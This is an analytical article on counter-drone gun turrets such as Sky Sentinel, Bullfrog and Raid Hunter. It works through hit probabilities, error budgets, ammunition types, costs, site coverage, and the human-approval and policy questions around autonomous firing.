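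The jet drone is easier to hit if it flies almost straight at the gun. If its path passes 200 m to one side of the turret, only a quarter of its speed is sideways when it is 800 m away. The lead falls to 33 m, and the miss caused by a 3% speed error falls to 1 m. This is a good reason to put a turret close to what it protects, although the drone looks smallest from the front.

According to a Ukrainian serviceman quoted in LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026), the Sky Sentinel turret works out where to aim in a fraction of a second, with an error of no more than 1 m, and its laser measures distance to within 20 to 50 cm. The laser figure is easy to accept, and an error of 50 cm changes the lead by only about 10 cm. The aiming figure is much more demanding. Against a drone flying at 300 km/h at a distance of 800 m, the lead is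 100 m, so the combined error in drone speed and bullet flight time could be no more than 1%. At 400 m, the combined error could be more than 2%. The serviceman did not say how far away the targets were.

"An error of 1 m" can also have more than one meaning. If it is the standard deviation in each direction, Strohm's figures imply that only 39% of shots would land within 1 m of the aiming point, and 86% within 2 m. Dispersion figures are ambiguous too. One supplier may quote the distance between the two most widely separated rounds in a group, and another the radius of a circle that contains half of them, which will be much smaller for the same gun.

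### Mechanical play

The Sky Sentinel engineers told Kabachynskyi that play, or slack in the mount, was one of their biggest engineering problems, because the mount has to move a great deal without any slack while also absorbing recoil. Every real bearing has a little play, so the practical goal is to make it too small to matter. A tenth of a millimetre of slack, ten centimetres from the pivot, can move the shot 0.8 m at 800 m. That may be acceptable against a Shahed, but ten times as much slack could move the shot 8 m, which is unacceptable against any target.

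Recoil makes play worse. If each shot knocks the barrel from one side of the play to the other, the rounds scatter more. If the barrel settles on one side, the whole burst lands off to that side. Play also grows as parts wear, so a test officer should measure where a new turret's rounds land and repeat the measurement after it has fired several thousand rounds.

### Firing from a moving vehicle

The US Army tested automated fire control on a moving vehicle at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in April 2026. Developers adapted Gunslinger, software originally written for a reconnaissance helicopter programme, to shoot at drones from the ground, and installed it on the Army's standard remotely operated gun mount (Barth, 2026, *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*). The software combines its own calculations with data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun aimed while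 both vehicle and drone move.

The system destroyed drones in the April trial, and the project's deputy lead called the results promising. Barth does not report how many drones it engaged or missed, how many rounds it fired, or how fast the vehicle and drones were moving. The team plans to raise both speeds in later tests, so they were probably modest in April. The trial shows that the method can work, but a buyer cannot estimate a kill probability from it.

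### How errors combine

An *error budget* lists every source of error and how far each one moves the shot. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, as in a radar cue. This budget is for the jet drone at 800 m, with a better speed estimate than before. The error sizes are illustrative, and each is one standard deviation.

| Source | Size of error | Miss at 800 m |
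|---|---|---|
| Drone's speed | 0.5% | 0.7 m |
| Bullet's flight time | 1% | 1.3 m |
| Crosswind | 2 metres a second | 0.6 m |
| Pointing | 1 milliradian | 0.8 m |
| Dispersion | 0.5 milliradians | 0.4 m |
| **Combined** | | **1.8 m** |

The combined error depends mostly on the largest single error. Eliminating barrel dispersion would leave the combined error at 1.8 m, while halving the flight-time error would cut it to 1.4 m. If the speed error were 3%, the total would be more than 4 m and the other errors in the table would make little difference. A supplier's claim of a very precise mount is therefore little help in judging accuracy until the other errors are known. Any sensor delay that the software fails to correct also belongs in the error budget.

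### Why a single round usually misses

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a simple formula for the chance that one round hits. It assumes that the errors are centred on the target and equally large in every direction:

P = 1 − e^(−R² ÷ 2σ²)

Here R is the radius of the target and σ is the standard deviation of the total error in each direction, both in metres. Errors in lead act mostly along the drone's path and hardly change the height of the shot, so a real pattern of misses is wider than it is tall. Washburn warns that people often use the formula where it is only approximate, but it is good enough to show the scale of the problem.

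Suppose that a drone's vulnerable parts amount to a disc with a radius of 0.5 m, and that the aiming error is 1.5 m in each direction and the dispersion 0.4 m, which makes a total error of 1.55 m. One round then has a 5% chance of hitting. Halving the total error would raise the chance to 19%, because the error is squared in the formula. The chance is similar, at 7%, for a quadcopter with a radius of 0.15 m and a total error of 0.4 m at 300 m.

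A bullet through a wing can leave a drone flying, while one through the engine or warhead will probably stop it. The formula assumes either a kill or no damage at all, which Washburn says is often unrealistic.

### Why more rounds help less than expected

Rounds from one burst do not have independent chances of hitting, because they share aiming errors. If the computer underestimates the drone's speed, the whole burst passes behind it. Suppliers and journalists often treat the rounds as independent, which would give 50 rounds with a 5% chance each a 92% chance of at least one hit.

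Strohm divides errors into three types. Fixed errors, such as a badly aligned sight, are the same every time the weapon fires. Variable errors, such as a wrong wind estimate, stay the same during one engagement but change before the next. Random errors change with every round, so they are the only type that gives each round a new chance to hit.

The next table applies this to the example above. In the second column, every round has its own error. In the third, the rounds in a burst share the 1.5 m aiming error and differ only by the 0.4 m dispersion. In the last, they share that aiming error but have a dispersion of 1.5 m.

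| Rounds fired | Separate errors | Shared aiming error, tight spread | Shared aiming error, wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 65% | 25% | 40% |
| 50 | 93% | 31% | 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% | 82% |

With a tight spread, a second 50 rounds adds only 5 percentage points, because most of those bursts land in the wrong place. A wider spread is worse for a single round but much better for a long burst. Washburn likewise writes that shots with a shared error should in general follow a pattern around the target. A very accurate gun can therefore be a poor anti-drone weapon if its fire control is less accurate.

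The average number of hits does not show whether the rounds in a burst share an error. A burst of 50 rounds with a 5% chance each scores 2.5 hits on average either way, but with a shared error and a tight spread, about a third of the bursts score eight hits each and the rest score none. A buyer should ask what fraction of engagements ended in a hit, because a high average can come from a few drones that were hit many times.

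*Multiple Round Hit Probabilities Associated with Combat Vehicle Fire Control Gun Systems* (Cerrato and Pfleger, 1974) analyses US Army vehicles firing at ground targets. It shows that when the error shared by all rounds is larger than the spread between them, and nobody corrects the aim, the average number of rounds needed for a first hit is infinite. This is because in some engagements the aim is so far off that the gun would practically never hit. A reported average of "40 rounds per drone" therefore probably leaves out the engagements in which the turret never hit.

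Correcting the aim between bursts makes a hit much more likely. If the turret fired five bursts of 10 rounds and each had a completely new aiming error, the chance of at least one hit would be 68%, compared with 31% for a single burst of 50. In practice the improvement is smaller, because the wind error and any misalignment stay the same from burst to burst.

Watching where shots miss is the best way to correct aim. According to the naval textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, the opening shots may miss even with the best equipment and crews, and gunners then adjust their fire from what they see. A turret that could track its own bullets could do the same, but at 800 m the first bullets take 1.2 seconds to reach the drone and the corrected ones take nearly as long again. The turret has only a few seconds to hit a jet drone.

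### Firing faster

A turret that starts preparing only when a jet drone is 1,000 m away can fire usefully for about 3.5 seconds. In that time, a heavy machine gun with a rate of about 500 rounds a minute fires roughly 30 rounds, and the Phalanx naval gun fires about 260. But the Phalanx weighs six tonnes, and 260 rounds is a sixth of its magazine.

A higher rate of fire also gives the drone less time to turn away during a burst. But it doesn't remove the error that all the rounds share, so it works best with a wide enough spread or with corrections between bursts.

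### Airburst rounds

An airburst round explodes near the drone and throws out fragments, so it does not need a direct hit. There are two common ways to set it off. A *proximity fuse* sends out a radio signal and detonates the round when the echo from the drone comes back. A *programmable* round bursts at a distance or time that the fire control sets beforehand. This setting has to be accurate, because a shell moving at 500 metres a second travels 5 metres in a hundredth of a second.

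In the example above, if a round stops the drone whenever it bursts within 2 m, a single round's chance of stopping it rises from 5% to 56%. That is better than the chance with 100 ordinary bullets that have a shared error and a tight spread. The 2 m figure is an assumption, and a buyer needs the real distance for each type of drone, because fragments that wreck a quadcopter may only dent a Shahed.

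Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, makes the M230LF, a 30 mm vehicle gun with two ammunition feeds. According to *Northrop Grumman breaks out the big guns at AUSA* (Terrill, 2026), the operator can switch between proximity rounds for drones and other rounds for armoured targets. The gun fires only 200 rounds a minute, less than half the rate of a heavy machine gun, but each round covers much more sky. *Northrop Grumman develops counter-drone gun system* (Blenkin, 2026) reports that the proximity round is effective against drones out to a couple of kilometres. Burch, writing for the company, says that a round that misses destroys itself, which limits the danger on the ground.

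The Turkish company ASELSAN offers a 25 mm gun turret, the Korkut 100/25 SB, that fires airburst rounds at up to 600 a minute. NextGen Defense (2025) gives its range as more than 1,000 m.

Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret, fires ordinary bullets, so a buyer should not expect it to hit as often as an airburst gun, whose rounds explode. The two kinds of ammunition are easy to confuse. Khrapchynskyi told NV that the robotic turrets make a jet drone fly into an expanding cloud of shrapnel, which describes airburst guns.

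### Shotguns

A shotgun fires many pellets at once, in a pattern roughly a metre wide at 40 or 50 m. The pellets arrive in about 0.15 seconds, during which a quadcopter turning at 2 g moves only about 20 cm from its predicted path. Shotguns therefore suit small, agile drones, but the pellets soon spread too thinly and lose speed.

LIVET, an Italian turret from Beretta and the technology company DUALEE, carries eight 12-gauge shotguns that fire programmable airburst shells. Newdick (2026) reports in *Beretta's New Counter-Drone System Packs Eight Benelli M4 Shotguns* that it can track up to five targets and that a person decides whether to fire. The makers demonstrated it to the Danish armed forces. Newdick suggests that eight guns could give a much higher chance of killing a single drone. They will raise it, but they share one mount and its aiming error, so they help less than eight independently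 aimed guns would.

Newdick reports that the French Army puts the best range for shotguns against drones at about 50 m, which an FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds. The 23 kg Edda turret has a longer claimed range of 10 to 100 m against drones at least 7 inches (18 cm) across, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). It first detects the drone by sound, then tracks it with a camera. The US Army tested the Edda on a self-driving Ford F-250 at Fort Bragg on 18 August 2026, in a live-fire exercise with trucks meant to clear a path for soldiers.

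### A dome of fixed barrels

At such short distances, turning the gun can take up most of the time available. An ordinary remotely operated turret can take 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to turn and steady itself, according to Army Recognition's *US Picket Defense's new Inferno RTC rotating turret stops a kamikaze drone* (2026). A drone at 120 km/h flies 17 to 50 m in that time.

The Inferno RTC, from the American company Picket Defense Systems, has barrels that point outwards at fixed angles from a continuously spinning dome. The computer fires whichever barrel is about to line up with the drone, so the system does not aim in the usual sense. The 20 kg version has 36 barrels and the 40 kg version more than 54. The company claims that the dome detects drones by sound and camera at 90 to 120 m and reliably destroys them within 40 m.

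The design replaces one aiming problem with two others. The barrels cover only certain angles of elevation. If these were 10 degrees apart, the lines of fire would be 7 m apart at 40 m, and a drone could pass 3.5 m from the nearest one. The computer also has to fire at exactly the right moment. If the dome made one turn a second, an error of a hundredth of a second would move the shot sideways by 2.5 m at that distance. Each shot therefore has to spread over several metres, so shotgun shells suit the dome better than the 5.56 mm rifle rounds it can also fire.

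According to Army Recognition's headline, the turret stops a drone in under three seconds, but the article describes a product launch and no firing trial. Its open questions include the real kill probability and how quickly a crew can reload dozens of barrels during an attack.

### Guided rounds

A guided round corrects its course in flight, so it can remove errors that would otherwise cause a miss. This matters most at long range. Even at an average of 700 metres a second, a shell takes about seven seconds to fly 5 km. A jet drone travels almost 800 m in that time, so any prediction of its path is unlikely to hold.

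Northrop Grumman's Raid Hunter is a 50 mm gun designed to fire such a round. A ground sensor tracks the drone and sends corrections to the shell by radio, and a proximity fuse detonates it near the target. Blenkin gives the range as about 10 km, while УНН's *У США розробляють 50-мм зенітку Raid Hunter* (2026) gives up to 5 km against Shaheds. The figures may refer to different targets.

The company puts the price at $3,000 to $7,000 a round and expects to fire two to four rounds at each target, for a total of $6,000 to $28,000 per target. Defense Daily reports a plan to fire one to three rounds per target from a 400-round magazine. The company also claims that an engagement costs 95.5% less than one with an interceptor missile, according to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman targets lower-cost air defence with $100 million Raid Hunter investment* (2026). If three rounds cost $15,000, the missile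 in that comparison would cost about $330,000, a small fraction of the price of a Patriot.

These figures are still forecasts. As of August 2026, the complete system had fired only in simulation, according to Army Technology (2026), and the company expects an operational prototype in summer 2027. Terrill reports that Raid Hunter has since completed "aeroballistic" testing and describes this as testing against aerial targets, but the word normally refers to how a projectile flies. Blenkin's account of the September trials fits the normal meaning, since it reports flight data but no drones shot down.

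### Range and cost compared

Makers publish ranges more readily than prices.

| Method | Example | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bullets | Sky Sentinel, 12.7 mm | Secret | $150,000 a turret |
| Shotguns | LIVET | About 50 m, the French Army's figure for shotguns | Unclear |
| Shotgun | Edda | 10–100 m | Unclear |
| Dome of fixed barrels | Inferno RTC | 40 m claimed | Cheap ammunition, turret price unclear |
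| Airburst rounds, faster fire | Korkut, 25 mm | More than 1,000 m | Unclear |
| Airburst rounds | M230LF, 30 mm | About 2 km | Unclear |
| Guided rounds | Raid Hunter, 50 mm | 5–10 km claimed | $3,000–7,000 a round, and about half the price of a missile battery for the system |

At these prices, a guided round makes sense against a jet drone that costs $100,000 or more, but not against an FPV drone that costs a few hundred dollars. For small drones, the useful measure is the total cost of rounds fired per drone stopped, including engagements in which every round missed.

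## Who or what decides to fire

Before a turret fires, a person or the system has to judge whether the object is a drone, whether it is hostile, whether to engage it now, whether the line of fire is safe and whether the gun has permission to fire. Suppliers often use the phrase "AI target recognition" for all of these judgements, but recognition covers only the first.

### What software can judge

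Software is best at identifying whether an object is a drone, using the radar track and camera image. The identification becomes more certain as the object gets closer, but that leaves less time to act.

The decision to fire now depends partly on calculations the computer can make, such as which drone will arrive first and at what range a burst has a fair chance of hitting. Unless someone reports it, the computer cannot determine that an interceptor drone is already chasing the same target. It also cannot determine which of two drones is a decoy and which is heading for a transformer. A rule such as "nearest first", which a person has to choose, settles these cases in advance.

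The crew can enter the directions and elevations in which the gun must not shoot, and software will apply those limits more reliably than a tired gunner. The camera may also show people or vehicles close to the line of sight. Neither the limits nor the camera helps much with what lies behind the drone, because a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses can land more than 6 km away. A line of fire that is clear when the gun fires may also not be clear when the bullets arrive, because an interceptor at 300 km/h flies 100 m in the 1.2 seconds that a bullet needs to cover 800 m.

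Permission to fire comes from the chain of command. NATO forces commonly use three settings. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at objects they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A turret's computer can store the setting, but if the data link fails just before the command post changes "free" to "tight", the turret keeps the old setting. A permission ought therefore to carry an expiry time.

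"Tight" and "free" differ only in how they treat unknown objects, and many small drones are unknown.

### Whose drone it is

Sensors cannot measure whether a drone is hostile. Both armies in Ukraine fly quadcopters of the same commercial makes, so even a perfect image of one does not show which side is flying it. Identification is even harder outside a war, where a drone over an American base may belong to a foreign spy, a police force or a teenager who has lost control of it, all of whom may have bought the same model.

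Identifying a friendly aircraft requires information from outside the camera image. Military aircraft have long carried transponders, which send a coded reply to a coded radio signal. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is weak evidence either way, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and many small drones carry none.

Friendly units can also report where their own drones are, but the reports must be recent, because an interceptor flying at 300 km/h travels more than 400 m in 5 seconds. Commanders can keep friendly drones out of a turret's sector or confine them to set routes and hours, but these restrictions fail when a damaged drone takes the shortest route home.

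A target's behaviour also helps to identify it. An object that flies at 400 km/h on a straight course from the front towards a power station is very probably a jet drone, particularly if the air force has just reported a launch. But a quadcopter that approaches a trench from the enemy's side may be an attacker or a returning friendly scout. Identification is therefore easier for a turret that defends a city against Shaheds than for one that defends a platoon, however good the software is.

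### Who fires in each mode

In manual operation, a person finds the target, aims and fires. In human-confirmed and supervised autonomous modes, software does most of that work. In unsupervised mode, the weapon fires by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it. The modes are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing, since a human-confirmed weapon then holds its fire and a supervised autonomous one shoots.

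| Mode | Who or what picks the target | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person | No shot | Hand-aimed machine gun |
| Human-confirmed | Software proposes, a person approves | No shot | Khyzhak, LIVET |
| Supervised autonomous | Software, within limits that people set | The gun fires | Phalanx in automatic operation |
| Unsupervised | The weapon | The weapon fires | Land mine |

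Khyzhak's mode is clear, because the Ukrainian defence ministry's description, which Unmanned Airspace quotes, has the operator confirm the engagement.

It is unclear whether a person decides when Sky Sentinel fires. In May 2025 Kabachynskyi wrote that the turret needs only radar data to detect, track, calculate and fire "all on its own", with no human intervention. But his example of intervention is a soldier aiming the gun by hand, so he may have meant only that nobody has to aim. In October 2026 UNITED24 Media, which also published Kabachynskyi's article, wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims.

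The developers may have added a human to the firing decision between the 2025 and 2026 accounts, or both accounts may describe the same arrangement, since both contrast the turret with hand aiming. Taken literally, the 2025 wording means that the software fires. The 2026 wording is unclear about who gives the order. It fits supervised autonomous mode, or human-confirmed mode if "monitoring" includes pressing a button. A buyer can find out in a few minutes by flying a target drone at the turret while the operator keeps both hands off the controls.

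Supervision also depends on how quickly a person can react. If someone needs 2 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, a heavy machine gun fires about 17 rounds in that time, and the Phalanx about 150. The person can prevent a second burst at a wrong target but probably not the first.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a turret's sensors track 1,000 birds and one drone in a day. If the software recognises the drone but mistakes 1% of the birds for drones, the operator gets 11 alerts, 10 of them for birds. A supplier could truthfully call this software 99% accurate, even though about 91% of its alerts would be wrong.

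This happens because birds far outnumber drones. The share of alerts that are real is D ÷ (D + B × f), where D is the number of drones the software recognises, B is the number of birds and f is the fraction of birds it mistakes for drones. The table shows how much this share varies from day to day, even with the same software.

| Situation | Real drones | Birds misread | Share of alerts that are real |
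|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 1% of birds misread | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Ordinary day, 0.1% misread | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ordinary day, 0.01% misread | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Day with a large raid, 1% misread | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A human approver who rejected every alert on the ordinary day would be right ten times out of eleven but would let the only drone through. After a few months with some 300 false alerts each, many people would start to reject by habit. A careful approver would do better, rejecting nine of the ten birds and approving the drone, but would still fire at one bird for each drone. Even that is optimistic, because the birds that reach the approver looked enough like drones to fool the software, and they may well fool a person who sees the same picture.

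After forty correct alerts in a row during a heavy raid, the operator expects the next one to be correct too, but a friendly interceptor may have triggered it.

In automatic mode, with no one to reject the birds, the gun would fire at all ten each day. At 20 rounds a burst, that is 200 rounds a day over the place it protects, and the gun might be aimed at a bird when a drone arrives. Few commanders would leave such a turret in automatic mode all day.

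They could switch it on only for raids. If the 50 drones come within three hours and the birds are spread evenly over the day, the software misreads only about one bird in that time, and 98% of alerts are real. The turret could also limit automatic fire to objects too fast to be birds. Neither measure protects friendly aircraft. If 20 friendly interceptors pass through the turret's range on the same night, even software that recognises every drone perfectly will be aiming at a friendly aircraft two times out of seven.

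A buyer who asks for a site's daily false alarms should therefore want separate counts for birds and for friendly aircraft.

### The American rules

The United States has the most detailed published policy on this question, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version and binds only the American military, so it does not apply to Ukrainian turrets. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

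The directive sorts weapons by what an operator has to do:

- An **autonomous** weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** system is an autonomous one that lets the operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A **semi-autonomous** system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

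Under the definition, a human-confirmed turret is semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks and identifies targets, cues the operator and chooses the moment to fire. The operator may approve a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group. Approving a type of aircraft does not count, so an order to shoot at all Shaheds would make the system autonomous.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that engage materiel (equipment, not people) to defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or threaten to saturate the defence. A similar exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted vehicles on operations.

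A supervised turret that guards an air base against attack drones fits this description almost exactly, but a different site or target could put it outside the exemption. As the directive is worded, an electricity substation with no staff is not an installation with personnel, and a lone quadcopter that hovers and takes photographs is unlikely to count as a time-critical attack. The exemption removes only the senior review. Officials must still document why the system qualifies, and the usual legal review, realistic testing and operator training are still required.

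The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and states explicitly that this does not mean never firing, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. A test officer needs a figure for how many wrong engagements per month are acceptable at the site, and against what kinds of objects.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to go by. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous with operator-supervised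 weapons, as the two accounts of Sky Sentinel illustrate.

Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. A bill covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) would make some of the directive's testing rules binding for fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons to Congress. NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve.

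Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been pressing officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. A memorandum of 28 September told them to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It also made a Pentagon task force the central repository of hazard assessments and of approved safety measures for these weapons, which could spare each base from repeating the same work.

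*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the 5 November version goes further, requiring officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This gives a safety officer who finds that a turret cannot tell friendly drones from hostile ones an extra reason to approve it, although drones over American bases are a real danger and slow paperwork can prolong it.

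### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main forum for discussing them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. Its November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war, with government experts to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

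Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats listed Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the others that resisted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Stanciuc's account suggests that support is weaker than the count implies. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and several supporters of firm rules made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

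The experts had at least agreed on a definition in September. Their report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that because of the word "capable", equipment that could feed data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and so need its own legal review. A radar several kilometres from the turret it serves could be an example.

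The American exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, while the Geneva wording depends on what the weapon can do. Destroying an unmanned aircraft does not normally kill anyone, so a supervised turret limited to drones would seem to fall outside the Geneva description. If the same software could also select a person and fire without approval, the turret might meet that description, even if its owner never used it that way.

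Much of the pressure for a ban concerns weapons aimed at people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", along with systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban could coexist with the American exemption for defence against equipment. Both distinguish objects from people, but a machine gun works equally well against either.

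### Bullfrog

Bullfrog, a turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, weighs about 136 kg and carries a 7.62 mm machine gun. The company also offers versions with a heavy machine gun, a 30 mm cannon or a six-barrelled gun. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), the software detects, identifies and tracks a target by itself, then presents it to an operator, who must approve the shot.

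In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog turret for L-MADIS, the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, which carries jammers and guns on small off-road vehicles. TechSpot puts the prototype contract at $6.2 million and identifies the turret as the 7.62 mm version. Roaten (2026) reports for Janes in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the turret's maker did not disclose the amount and that the version is unclear. The company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed the turret.

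The company sells Bullfrog as a counter-drone weapon, but TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the turret switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no software protection in the footage that would stop the turret from treating people as targets. A safeguard could exist without appearing in a promotional video, but the footage is reasonable evidence that the turret can follow ground targets. Khyzhak can as well, since Unmanned Airspace lists recognition of ground targets among its functions.

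Soldiers have fired this type of machine gun at people for decades, and vehicle crews already do so by remote control, so an operator who uses Bullfrog against an enemy soldier does nothing legally new. Software can now find and follow the soldier first, which is new. The American directive requires no senior review for a semi-autonomous weapon, whether its targets are drones or people, but it would require one for a Bullfrog that fired at people by itself. The need for review therefore depends on whether an operator must press a button to approve firing. TechSpot argues that pressing it means little when software has already selected, tracked and recommended the target.

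### Is the approval worth its seconds?

Supporters of automatic fire argue that human approval uses up firing time. A jet drone crosses the last kilometre in 9 seconds, and if approval takes 2 seconds, the gun fires about 17 fewer rounds. An operator who has to approve ten drones one after another may also become the slowest part of the defence. Nobody is aboard the drone, so a wrong decision about it usually does less harm than a wrong decision about a crewed aircraft. Navies have accepted automatic fire against missiles since the 1980s for the same reason.

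This argument is weaker for jet drones than it looks. A good thermal camera can recognise a drone with a 2.5 m wingspan at about 1,670 m, which gives the operator 6 seconds to decide before the drone comes within 1,000 m. Once the operator approves, the turret can fire at the best moment without further approval and still be semi-autonomous under the directive. Approving a whole flight of drones at once would solve much of the saturation problem. A friendly interceptor may fly into the line of fire after approval, so the approval should lapse when another aircraft comes close, as well as when the turret loses track of the drone.

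The case for automatic fire is stronger against small FPV drones. The same camera recognises one only 7 seconds before it arrives, so an operator cannot be consulted well in advance. But software is also least able to judge these targets, because they look the most like birds and both sides fly the same models. Khyzhak, which defends against these drones, still requires an operator to press a button before it fires.

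Critics claim that operators only rubber-stamp what the software proposes, which is plausible and can be tested. With the gun unloaded, a test officer can mix wrong targets into a trial, such as a friendly drone, a large bird or a dummy on a rooftop, without telling the operators which ones they are, and count how many they approve. Stopping most of them would justify the 2 seconds that human approval takes, but an operator who approves nearly all of them only adds delay. The result will depend on the screen as much as on the person, because a box labelled "drone, 97%" gives an operator less to judge from than a display that also shows a magnified picture, the track's history and the positions of friendly aircraft.

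To reduce the risk to people, a buyer can ask for limits that do not depend on the operator, such as a lock that prevents automatic fire below a certain elevation angle. With a 5-degree lock, the turret could still fire automatically at anything higher than about 87 m at a distance of 1 km, so the lock would matter little against Shaheds that pass overhead. At 300 m, it would rule out automatic fire at anything below about 26 m, including many FPV drones, so a front-line unit would probably refuse it and rely on human approval for targets near the ground.

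Changing a turret's software can remove a lock built into it. The American directive requires new tests after such changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon will be used against a substantially different set of targets. Buyers elsewhere can write the same conditions into the contract, along with a list of the people who may remove the lock and a log of when they do so.

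## How many turrets a site needs and what they cost

A gun that can hit drones up to 1 km away covers about 3.1 square kilometres. Kyiv has an area of some 840 square kilometres, equal to about 270 such circles. Because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps, covering the city would take about 320 turrets, or $48 million worth of Sky Sentinels.

The turret's developers estimate that a city needs only 10 to 30 turrets, according to UNITED24 Media. Thirty turrets cover at most 94 square kilometres, or 11% of Kyiv, so the estimate makes sense only if the turrets guard chosen sites and the routes to them. Kyiv has more than twelve, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October that eight more would go up in the surrounding region, Meduza reported.

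A longer range would greatly reduce the number of turrets needed, because the area each turret covers grows with the square of its range. The Kyiv Post gives the M2 machine gun an effective range of 1.5 km against aircraft, which would cut the 320 turrets to about 140. But a bullet takes roughly 3 seconds to fly that far, and a crossing jet drone travels more than 300 m in that time, so 1 km is a safer range to plan for.

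Companies also have to choose what to guard. Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest express-delivery company, runs its own air defence and has shot down Shaheds, its co-owner said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Delivery Giant Built Its Own Air Defense*. Putting a Sky Sentinel at each of its 16,800 branches would cost $2.5 billion, about three times the company's revenue in the first half of 2026.

### What shrinks the circle

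A gun's reach is a dome, so it covers a smaller circle at greater heights. A drone flying at 800 m comes within 1 km of the gun only if it passes within 600 m of the point directly overhead. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), therefore spaces neighbouring systems so that their coverage overlaps at ground level, which limits the gaps higher up.

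Buildings often reduce a gun's coverage more than height does. The table shows the area that a gun 2 m above the ground can reach if 20 m roofs surround it.

| Drone's height | Open ground | Roofs 200 m away | Roofs 50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3.1 km² | 0.9 km² | 0.06 km² |
| 100 m | 3.1 km² | 3.1 km² | 0.2 km² |
| 300 m | 2.9 km² | 2.9 km² | 2.2 km² |
| 800 m | 1.1 km² | 1.1 km² | 1.1 km² |

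Roofs 50 m from the gun hide a jet drone flying at an altitude of 100 m until it is 270 m away, 2.4 seconds before it is overhead. Mounting the turret on one of those roofs restores nearly the whole circle of coverage if the roof can take the weight and recoil and the crew can carry ammunition up to it.

The crew also has to bar directions in which a stray burst would be unacceptable. A tower block might rule out 60 degrees, a sixth of the circle, at low elevations. The turret must also avoid hitting its neighbours. In a pattern without gaps, each turret has six neighbours about 1.7 km away, and if it keeps its barrel 10 degrees clear on both sides of each one, it loses a third of its low-angle fire. Turrets that guard the same site are closer together, and if a drone flew between two of them, each would fire towards the other. Giving every turret an outward-facing sector avoids this but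 reduces the number that can fire at the same drone.

### Where to stand

A building within a turret's range may still be unsafe, because the turret has to hit the drone before it arrives. Suppose a turret stands 500 m east of a substation. A jet drone flying in from the east at 400 km/h is in range for 13.5 seconds before it reaches the substation. One from the north or south is in range for about 8 seconds, and one from the west for only 4.5. A turret beside the substation has 9 seconds from every side, so that is the better place for a single gun unless the drones reliably come from one direction.

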